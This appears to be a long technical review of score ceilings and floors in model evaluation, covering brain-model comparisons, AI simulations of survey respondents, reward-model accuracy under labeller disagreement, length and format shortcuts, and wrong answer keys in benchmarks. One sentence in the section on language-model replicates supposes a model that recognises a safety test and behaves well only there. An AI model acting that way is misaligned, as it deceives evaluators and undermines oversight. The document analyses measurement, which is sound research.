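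One proposal is to compare models with brains through the *inter-animal transform class*, the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible. Mappings that are too strict miss real similarities. One method that paired individual units gave the lowest scores between copies, between 31 mice, and between people in a brain scanner. An overly flexible mapping can make different layers look alike, as the seven-layer network did.

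Allowing for the activation function helped with the mouse recordings, but linear regression did about as well on human brain scans, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect. The analysis of model copies assumes that different random seeds produce variation similar to the natural variation between animals, which Thobani and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain.

A mapping between two brains has to work in both directions, so a mapping between a model and a brain should too. Several vision networks scored about the same when used to predict human brain scans. Predicting the networks from the scans separated them clearly, because features that no brain has are hard to predict from a brain.

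*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes making similarity between brains the standard a model must meet. A researcher would measure the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and every animal, after correcting for noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger.

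Some models come close to this standard, reaching about 90% of the consistency between animals on common tests of object recognition in macaques, and nearly as much in the visual cortex of mice. In one region of the primate frontal cortex, the best models fall far short. Feather and colleagues complain that papers often put such comparisons in a supplement and stress the gap to the higher ceiling from repeated recordings of one brain, which makes old benchmarks seem to have more room for improvement than they do.

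The point about general models of vision is fair, but a statistical test on few animals will often miss a real difference, so a poor model could pass the proposed test. It would be safer to require researchers to show that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance.

### People as their own ceiling

Survey researchers apply the same idea to AI simulations of particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

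The first version of the paper became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this was not the share of answers that the simulations got right. It was their accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the raw accuracies. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, people matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. The last two columns of the table follow from these figures:

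| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest accuracy | Normalised score (floor: most common answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 0.05 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.50 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.67 |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 0.79 |

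Dividing by retest accuracy is a poor way to report these results because it sets the floor at zero. Demographic details seem to achieve 76% of what is possible, yet they are barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Interviews improve accuracy much more, and the normalised scores make this clearer.

The retest accuracy isn't quite a ceiling either. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always predicts yes would be right 80% of the time. If all the questions had two possible answers, a retest accuracy of 79.5% would be compatible with a true ceiling from 79.5% to about 88%, depending on how the uncertainty is spread across questions. Park and colleagues call their figure a benchmark for consistency, which is more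 accurate than calling it a maximum.

The results depend on the kind of question. For personality traits, simulations built from interviews and surveys correlated with people's own scores at 0.86, compared with 0.73 for simulations built from demographic details and 0.95 for people's own retest. In economic games with real money, the simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the floor of 0.28 set by predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own retest error was 0.21.

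In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found the same problem in *digital twins*, which are simulations built from people's earlier survey answers. They reanalysed Twin-2K-500, in which about 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions and later repeated 88 of them. The retest accuracy was 81.6% and the twins' accuracy was 72.7%, or 89% of the retest figure. But predicting each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers scored 75.6%. With that as the floor and the retest as the ceiling, the twins' normalised score is −0.48. The average answer also beat the simulations in the paper's three other datasets.

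*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares its twins with 1,000 random simulations. This is a useful check that a result isn't luck, but it sets a much lower floor, since random guessing was right only 35% of the time in Park and colleagues' survey.

To measure how well the twins predicted individual differences, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. About 61% of the variance in the resulting differences was stable between the two occasions, which is the ceiling on the share a prediction could explain. The twins explained 5.3% of the variance, or about 9% of the ceiling. Most of the stable variance came from people's reactions to particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers.

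In another of the datasets, the simulations explained 4.4% of these differences. The small signal is real, since it fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues assigned each set of predictions to the wrong person. Training on human answers made the simulations' answers in that dataset nearly as varied as people's, but the trained simulations captured less of how each person reacted to particular questions.

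### Targets that change and errors that repeat

A retest ceiling is valid only if the target stays the same between measurements. If some of Park and colleagues' participants changed their minds within the two weeks, their answers differ partly because of that change and not only because of noise. A simulation that accurately captured their original opinions could then score above the retest accuracy.

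Under simple assumptions, a researcher can separate change from noise with three measurements, but not with two. If there is only noise, the first and third measurements should correlate as strongly as the first and second. Gradual change makes the correlation weaker over the longer interval. For example, if neighbouring measurements correlate at 0.72 and the first and third at 0.648, reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648, or 0.8, assuming that reliability is constant and each change is independent of earlier ones. The ceiling for predicting a single measurement is then √0.8, or 0.89. A researcher who treated 0.72 as the reliability would have put the ceiling at 0.85.

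*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* estimates a noise ceiling by comparing the brain activity for finger movements in each session with the average of the other sessions. It uses a separate regression to test whether the differences in activity between fingers changed systematically from session to session.

Replicates can also share an error. For example, the same tiredness or head position may affect all the brain recordings from a session. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, balanced their splits across sessions for this reason, but warn that this can't remove every shared effect.

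Shared bias is a greater danger when the raters are language models. *Stable Personas* (2026) had three models from different companies rate how strongly simulated people showed signs of ADHD. The ratings had a reliability of 0.90 across 3,473 conversations, but the paper cautions that this could reflect biases the models share. Human experts therefore rated 20 of the texts, and the agreement between their ratings and the models' was 0.95. With so few texts, the confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.99, so a substantial shared bias remains possible.

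### Reaching the ceiling with the wrong model

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) shows that a model can score at the ceiling without having captured everything the data can reveal, even with millions of observations.

Avitan and Golan used a dataset in which people saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. People often disagree on this task. To estimate the ceiling, they took 1,000 sets of pictures that 30 people had judged, and predicted each person's choice from the most common choice among the others. This was right 67.8% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. They then fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human choices, using a linear mapping to reweight and mix each network's features. Several networks came close to the ceiling, and no single network was significantly better than the rest.

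Nobody knows which network, if any, works like human vision, so Avitan and Golan created positive controls by simulating data with a known answer. In each simulation, they used one fitted network to generate choices in place of people, adding enough randomness to match human disagreement. They then tested how well each of the 20 networks, starting from its original features, could predict these choices. If the method is sound, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

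The method often picked the wrong network. With a few thousand choices, it was right less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000, it was right less than half the time. With 4.2 million, its accuracy was still below 80%, and it fell to about 70% when Avitan and Golan added ten more networks.

The errors were systematic, with one network repeatedly scoring highest on data that others had produced. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The linear mapping seems to cause much of the problem, because it can reshape a network's features so much that they no longer reflect how the original network organised the pictures. Networks whose features changed a lot in the fitting were harder to identify.

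Less flexible mappings made the right network easier to identify but lowered prediction accuracy. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures on which the networks disagree, and limiting the mappings to those that differences between individuals justify, much as Thobani and colleagues propose. Avitan and Golan tested only one behavioural task, so the error rates may be quite different for brain recordings. Real studies are also harder than the simulations, because the true model is almost certainly not among the candidates.

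Brain data show signs of the same problem. Nakamura and colleagues scanned eight people who had viewed the same 515 pictures several times, identified the patterns of activity that recurred across repeats, and checked which of these each network could predict. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and an untrained one with random weights had nearly equal accuracy. In 23 of these, the two networks differed in which patterns they could predict, and the difference was larger than in 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. Checking which patterns a model predicts can therefore reveal differences that are not visible in a single score.

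### Replicates of a language model's behaviour

Measuring a self-mapping ceiling for a language model's behaviour requires choosing what to repeat. The easiest replicate to collect is another answer from the same model to the same prompt. *Plausible but Not Valid* does this with simulated survey respondents and compares their consistency with a published human retest reliability of 0.78.

New samples on the same prompt measure only the randomness in how a model picks its words. A researcher can nearly eliminate this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, which raises the ceiling to almost 1. But the higher ceiling doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way if the prompt were slightly different. If a model recognises a safety test and behaves well every time, new samples will agree perfectly even if it behaves differently elsewhere.

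Paraphrased prompts address part of this problem. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), another study of simulated people with and without ADHD, combined five models, three personas, three prompts and two scenarios, with 50 runs of each combination. This design can separate the variation between runs of one prompt from the variation between prompts. If wording has a large effect, a ceiling based on repeated runs of the same prompt is too high for claims about the model's general behavior. But a paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and a different answer may then be correct, so researchers need to check that people consider the versions equivalent.

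Retraining the model with a different random seed is the closest equivalent to testing another individual. It is the right replicate for a claim about a training method, such as the claim that it makes models more honest, because a single trained model might be unusual. Thobani and colleagues did this with small vision networks, but for a large language model it means paying for the whole training run again. Repeating only the final stages of training costs much less, but the resulting models all inherit whatever the shared earlier stages produced.

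A model can change while keeping the same name. Park and colleagues note that the closed model they used may behave differently between versions. A repeat collected after an update may therefore differ because the model has changed, so researchers should record the exact version and collect the repeats close together in time.

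## Disagreement among labellers and the accuracy of reward models

People disagree about which response is better, so no reward model can match every label. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how divided people are over each pair, and on whether the test's labels come from one person or several.

### The best score when people disagree

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and the label comes from one person chosen at random. A reward model has to put one response above the other. If it puts A first, it matches the label with probability p, and if it puts B first, with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is side with the majority, so the ceiling for this pair is

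max(p, 1 − p)

Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The rate at which two people agree is below the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy unless people are unanimous or split exactly in half. The ideal model always predicts the majority's choice, so it predicts a person's label better than a second person does, who is sometimes in the minority.

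If a test has equal numbers of three kinds of pair, on which 95%, 75% and 55% of people prefer the same response, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is the average of those figures, 75%. Two people would agree on only 68% of the pairs. As with essay scores, the ceiling is higher than the rate of agreement between people, here by seven points.

Agreement does narrow down where the ceiling can be. If two people agree with probability a, the ceiling is at least a and at most ½ + √((a − ½) / 2). The lower limit applies when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper limit when people are equally divided on all pairs. For the example, this gives a range from 0.68 to 0.80. (The same argument gave the range for people who answered a survey twice.)

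Early work on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses reward models to train language models, shows how easily the rate at which labellers agree can be mistaken for the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported that labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. The reward models may still have had room to improve, because the ceiling could have been anywhere from 73% to 84%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found a similar rate of agreement among researchers, 73%.

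### Labels from a majority vote

In many datasets, each pair's label is the majority choice of several people. This raises the ceiling, because the majority of a small panel is more likely than one person to agree with the majority of the population. For three labellers, the probability of agreement is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is now the larger share of the population. The table shows the results for the three kinds of pair.

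| Quantity | p = 0.95 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.55 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Ceiling, label from one person | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Ceiling, majority of 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling, majority of 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Ceiling, majority of 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

People are equally divided in the second and last rows. A reward model that scores 75% has therefore reached the ceiling if each label comes from one person, but could still gain eight points if the labels come from panels of five. So a paper that reports accuracy should also report how many people voted on each pair.

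### Two ceilings for graphic design

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calculates ceilings for a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic design. Ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts and six pairs of images per prompt, making 4,320 pairs in total. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%.

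One of the ceilings is a *leave-one-out* figure, meant to measure how accurately a single designer predicts the majority of the other four. Zhu and colleagues calculate it for each pair by dividing the size of the majority by five, which gives 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.8 for a 4–1 split and 0.6 for a 3–2 split. The average across pairs is 0.741.

But this formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. On a 3–2 split, the other four votes are tied 2–2 for each of the three designers in the majority, and are 3–1 against each of the other two. If a tie counts as half right, a single designer's accuracy on these pairs is 0.3, not 0.6. Accuracy on the other pairs stays the same, so the average falls to 0.60.

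Random votes are a good test of the two calculations. If all five designers chose at random, none of them could predict the others better than chance, so a leave-one-out figure should be 0.5. The corrected calculation gives exactly 0.5, while the published formula gives 0.69. (The paper lists 0.625 for random votes, but that is the probability of a 3–2 split, not the average share of votes for the winner.)

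Nine existing AI systems agreed with the panel's majority on 50% to 54% of pairs, and a small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' votes reached 61.1%. They describe the network as 13 points short of a single designer, but after the correction, which removes the designer's own vote, the two are about level.

Their other ceiling is the accuracy of an *oracle*, an imaginary predictor that is always right when the panel votes 5–0 or 4–1 and no better than chance when it splits 3–2. The oracle scores 0.767, 0.026 above the leave-one-out figure. Zhu and colleagues call any accuracy above 0.78 suspect, because it probably means that test data leaked into training or that the labels are faulty.

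Both assumptions about the oracle are wrong, one understating its accuracy and the other overstating it. An oracle that knew which image most designers prefer would beat chance on 3–2 splits, because if a share p of all designers prefer image A, then A wins a share p of those splits. The trained network did beat chance, getting 60.2% of these pairs right. But a panel can also vote 4–1 against the image that most designers prefer, and the oracle would then be marked wrong.

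These errors nearly cancel out. The frequencies of all three kinds of split can be reproduced to within half a percentage point by assuming that the share of designers who prefer a given image varies from pair to pair according to a symmetric beta distribution. If that assumption holds, a perfect predictor would be right on about 63% of the 3–2 splits and 87% of the other pairs, or 76% overall. A sixth designer would match the panel's majority about 61% of the time. The warning about scores above 0.78 is therefore sensible, although the reasoning behind it is faulty. The network is already about as accurate as an individual designer and has about 15 points left to gain.

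### Why a few labels per item are not enough

The 0.741 also reflects a more general mistake, which is to treat the split in a small panel as the split in the population. Suppose people are evenly divided over a pair, so that the ceiling for predicting one person's choice is 0.5. Three labellers can't split evenly, and will vote 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so the larger side has an average share of 0.75. On the test with three kinds of pair, this method would give a ceiling of 0.84 instead of 0.75. For the designers, the ceiling for predicting one person's choice, estimated from the beta curve, is about 0.66, not 0.741.

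*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measures how much having few labellers can distort a score ceiling. It uses GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 short texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions merged into seven classes, the estimated ceiling for predicting one labeller's choice is 74.2% if the observed votes are assumed to reflect how labellers in general would vote. An estimator designed for small samples puts it at 60.9%. A widely available classifier scored 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first ceiling but slightly above the second.

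Inoshita treats a score above the ceiling as a warning, because it may mean that the ceiling estimate is too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score refer to different kinds of label. Such a score doesn't show that the classifier is superhuman.

Estimating a ceiling and testing a predictor on the same votes is also circular. On the test with three kinds of pair, a predictor that outputs the majority of three labels will match those same labels 84% of the time, but a fourth person's label only 71% of the time. The 84% is too high because the predictor's output is computed from the labels used to score it.

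Inoshita avoids this circularity by splitting the labellers of each text into two groups. One group's labels are used to estimate the ceiling, and the other's are used to test the classifier. This makes each group even smaller. In the example, the 71% is below the true ceiling of 75% because the majority of three votes is sometimes wrong, so more labels are still needed.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness rather than a real difference of opinion. Both kinds limit the score on a given set of labels, but better labelling could remove the careless errors. Inoshita therefore fits a model in which each labeller sometimes gives a random answer, and subtracts the estimated effect. Depending on the method, between 38% and 103% of the classifier's errors seem unavoidable. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of them are, which is the only claim that holds under every variation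 of the method. With the same cautious method, the figure for a classifier of offensive language is 41%.

These tests involve emotions and offensiveness, not preferences between responses. But most preference datasets have just as few labellers per item, so their ceilings also need to be reported as ranges.

The choice of labellers matters as well as their number. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) report that 18.6% of harm labels flipped when they filtered the raters. If each label is either "harmful" or "harmless", a model that reproduced every original label would score 81.4% against the new ones. A ceiling for harm judgements therefore applies only to a particular group of raters. Filtering can remove careless raters, but also those who have a different idea of what is harmful.

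### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Some reward-model benchmarks avoid disagreement by using responses that are right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of the areas, each prompt has one acceptable response and three unacceptable ones, and the reward model has to give the acceptable one the highest score, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and uses a more complicated scoring rule.

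The ceiling should be close to 100%, because a correct solution to a maths problem stays correct however many people dislike it. What remains is the risk of wrong labels, and this varies by area:

- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks whether the response complies.
- For maths, Malik and colleagues took the most common answer from many attempts and then checked every item by hand.
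- For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response, and Malik and colleagues kept it only if the two agreed. They checked only a sample by hand, so an error that both models make could remain in the labels.
- For safety, a language model applied written rules on when to refuse, and people checked every item.

The best model in the 2025 paper averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on precise instructions. If the labels are sound, the low score on instructions reflects a real weakness rather than disagreement among labellers. But even a perfect safety score would show only that a reward model follows the benchmark's rules on refusals. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid cases where users disagree about what a model should do.

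A reward model that is accurate within each prompt may still be poor for other purposes. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, which requires comparing responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on 378 prompts with four responses each. One person had rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward-model scores and measured the average helpfulness of those responses.

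Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings gave 3.73. Six reward models scored between 3.20 and 3.33, which is 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection. Even a perfect judge of helpfulness would probably score below 3.73, because each response has only one rating and some of the top ratings come from unusually generous raters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore call 3.73 an upper bound on the observed ratings, not on true quality.

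They also trained small reward models in two ways. Models that learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly, while models that also learned each prompt's average rating ranked 75.3% correctly. But on the same filtering task, the second kind selected responses with an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 for the first, so a developer who chose by pair accuracy would have picked the worse filter.

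### How far length alone can go

The floor for a reward model's accuracy is often higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. People tend to prefer longer responses, so a program that only counts words can do better than chance. In the data used for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of pairs. A reward model that scores 65% on this data is only seven points better than a word count.

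The problem is far worse in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging quality. It uses outputs that language models generated at different intended levels of quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. People picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been 32 percentage points more accurate. Even a score of 99% on such a test would not be evidence that a reward model can recognise quality.

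One remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Always choosing the longer response gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50% over the two groups. A reward model that gets 90% on the first group and 30% on the second averages 60% and clearly relies on length, while one that gets 65% on both does not.

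*JudgmentBench* also generated new versions of the responses so that the worse one was now longer, and asked the same people to judge the pairs again. But a rewritten response may differ in more than length, and a long response may be better because it contains more useful analysis. The floor shows how much of the score length could explain, but not that the labellers, or a reward model with the same score, judged by length alone.

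Formatting can provide the same kind of shortcut. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that in the maths questions of the original RewardBench, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading. A program that only looked for the box would score 100%, so the floor is as high as the ceiling. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one leading reward model fell from 95% to 73%. Another hardly changed, so some models were judging the maths, but nobody could have told which ones from the original scores.

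### Responses without their prompt

A response is good or bad only in relation to what the user asked, so it is useful to measure a reward model's accuracy without the prompt. If the model still ranks most pairs correctly, the fluency, tone, length or format of the responses must be enough to identify the better one.

Wu and colleagues came close to this test by enciphering the prompt. They replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, explained the cipher, and left both responses in plain English. Seven reward models ranked 71% to 92% of the pairs correctly with the original prompt. With the enciphered prompt, six of them still ranked 60% to 68% correctly, while the seventh fell to 28%, far below chance.

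Some models might have deciphered the prompt, since this cipher is common on the internet. Wu and colleagues therefore also used a much rarer one that shifts letters by two places. The same six models scored 59% to 66% with it, which suggests that deciphering had little effect on their scores. For these models, a floor of about 60% to 65% would be more realistic than 50%.

Even this floor may be too low, because an enciphered prompt is unlike anything in a reward model's training and may disrupt its judgement of the responses. A new model trained on the responses alone would give a stricter floor, since it would learn to use whatever clues they contain.

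Another way to remove the information is to pair each response with the wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. Across six reward models, responses scored highest under their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Reward models therefore react strongly to whether a response fits the prompt.

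A drop in scores under the wrong prompt doesn't show how much the prompt contributes to pair accuracy. Suppose two answers to a question about tax get scores of 5 and 4, and both drop by three points when the question is replaced with one about cooking. The lower scores reflect the mismatch, but the model still ranks the answers in the same order. To find a floor for pair accuracy, researchers need to count how many pairs keep their correct order under the wrong prompt, as well as measure how far the scores fall.

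A benchmark can also be designed so that ignoring the prompt never helps. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual explanation is matched with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks these two responses the same way both times, so it is right for one prompt and wrong for the other. If the test compares every pair of responses under both of their prompts, that scorer's accuracy is exactly 50%.

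One reward model averaged 78.4% on RewardBench 2 but scored 70.0% on *RMGAP*, and for another the scores were 73.1% and 64.7%. The *RMGAP* scores are also much closer to chance, since guessing gets 50% there and about 25% on RewardBench 2. But the ceiling on *RMGAP* is harder to determine, because the labels assume that each prompt clearly calls for one style. For example, a teenager might well prefer a terse definition to the response the label favors. Asking several people to match prompts with responses would show how often the assumption holds.

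### Minorities that an average hides

Critics of reward models object to predicting what people prefer on average. Suppose 60% of users always want blunt answers and 40% always want cautious ones. If each label comes from one person, a reward model that always scores the blunt answer higher reaches the accuracy ceiling of 60%. If each label is the majority vote of a large panel, the same model's accuracy approaches 100%, even though it is always wrong about what 40% of users prefer.

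The ceiling of 0.6 applies to a model that must give every user the same ranking. A model given the user's type could score 1.0. Some of the apparent noise in the labels may therefore be information about users that the test leaves out.

It is difficult to tell from the votes of small panels whether labellers share a weak common taste or belong to factions with different tastes. Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a majority of designers prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, but Zhu and colleagues found cycles on only 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. They conclude that the designers share a weak common taste.

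That conclusion is too strong. If three designers share one ranking and the other two hold the exact opposite, the three win every vote and no cycles appear, so a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out a permanent minority. In one panel, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting a second round of judgements or giving more weight in training to designers who agree with the others. Giving this designer less weight would improve the labels if the designer was careless, but it would make a minority view even harder to see if the designer simply has different taste.

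*Distributional reward models* are one reply to the objection. They predict a range of scores for each response, or the share of people who would prefer it, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed estimating a distribution of scores so that developers can see where people's judgements diverge. Developers can then avoid responses that a sizeable minority would strongly dislike, even if their average score is high.

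Accuracy doesn't measure how closely these predictions match the split among people. On a pair that divides people 55 to 45, a model that predicts 55% and one that predicts 95% have the same accuracy because both rank the same response first. *Log loss* distinguishes them because the penalty is larger when a model assigns a lower probability to the response a person chose. The average loss is 0.99 bits for the model that predicts 55% and 1.99 bits for the one that predicts 95%. The best attainable value on this pair is 0.99 bits, so it serves as the ceiling.

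A developer using a distributional model still has to decide whose preference should win. The model also needs better data than an ordinary reward model. If three people vote on a pair that divides people 55 to 45, treating the observed vote shares as the true shares gives an average estimate of 0.68 bits for the lowest attainable loss, so even an ideal model would appear to have a lot of room to improve. The standard error of an estimated share near one half is about 22 percentage points with five labellers and 5 points with 100. A developer who wants to find out how large a minority is may therefore learn more from 100 labels on each of 1,000 pairs than from one label on each of 100,000.

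## Faulty answer keys and trivial respondents in benchmarks

When each question has one right answer, differences in taste no longer limit the score, so the ceiling should be close to 100%. When it is lower, the usual cause is errors in the answer key. If a fraction e of the keyed answers is wrong, a perfect solver scores about 1 − e, because it loses a point on each of those questions.

A system that repeats the key's errors can score more. Let a be its accuracy on the questions with sound keys, and m the share of the wrong keys that it matches. Its score is

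a(1 − e) + m × e

If 10% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%. Suppose a weaker system saw the key during training. If it gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and repeats 80% of the key's errors, it scores 93.5%, and the benchmark ranks it above the perfect solver.

### A ceiling from 197 telephone clips

Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, worked out such a ceiling for a set of Tamil phone calls. A voice assistant has to judge at every pause whether the caller has finished or is only thinking, and the dataset labels 18,485 pauses as one or the other. Santhoshkumar first labelled them by rule. One person then listened to 197 clips without seeing the labels and agreed with the rule on only 70.1%. For pauses that the rule called unfinished, agreement was 44.4%, worse than a coin toss. The rule had mostly detected where a transcriber chose to start a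 new line.

Had those labels stayed, a detector that judged exactly like the listener would have scored about 70% on the 197 clips. Santhoshkumar instead had a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, listen to all the clips and relabel them. How accurate the new labels are depends on whether two other pieces of evidence, the other speaker's behaviour and the transcriber's line breaks, point the same way:

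| Evidence | Share of the test set | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 62.3% | 99.3% |
| Conflicts | 37.7% | 93.5% |

The ceiling is the weighted average, 0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%. The best detector scores 86.13%, which leaves 11 points to gain.

The 97.1% is imprecise because Gemini and the listener disagreed on only about five of the 197 clips, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%. Santhoshkumar also overruled the listener on three clips after seven models had all contradicted the original verdict. A second hearing showed that the models were right, but corrections prompted by disagreement can only raise the ceiling. These problems matter little while the best detector scores 86%, but they would matter for one near 97%, especially since Gemini also produced the training labels. A detector could learn Gemini's mistakes and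 be marked correct for repeating them.

### Checking the questions that models get wrong

To save work, most audits check only the questions that models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam, so a model that answered all 25 correctly would have scored only 92%.

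In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 benchmarks that many developers regarded as solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model got it wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory school maths problem mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They call the cleaned versions *platinum benchmarks*, on which a model should be able to score 100%.

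| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Share of models' errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU, high-school maths only | 270 | 2 | 5% |

(The paper's text puts the error rate of GSM8K at 5%, but its counts give 9%.)

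Models had been scoring about 95% on GSM8K, and faults in the benchmark accounted for about half of their remaining errors, though a common view blamed it for all of them. The average model made 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 after the sample was cleaned.

In the ceiling 1 − e, e has to be the share of questions on which a perfect solver would contradict the key, which can be far smaller than the share an auditor would call faulty. In the same figures, 9% of the questions were faulty, but the average model scored almost 97%, well above the 91% ceiling obtained by counting every faulty question in e. Only about five of its errors fell on the 27 faulty questions, so it gave the key's answer to the other 22 or so. This can happen because an ambiguous question often has an obvious intended answer.

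The method also misses questions on which every model agrees with a wrong answer key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. Auditors also make mistakes. On 100 MMLU questions that a team of 14 experts had already rechecked, the two audits disagreed on one, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Cleaning a benchmark is worthwhile because it uncovers real failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in families of four variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four variants. If 5% of the answer keys had been wrong, a reader might have dismissed the occasional failures as noise.

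### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong keys are a bigger problem in hard benchmarks, partly because of how people build them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from 2,500 expert questions, rejecting any submission that leading models could answer. But models also "fail" an easy question if its key is wrong. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%.

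Human reviewers then had to catch the faulty answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that these reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer in full. The article covers an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. Using AI and human reviewers, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. The exam's organisers did their own check and put the figure at 18%.

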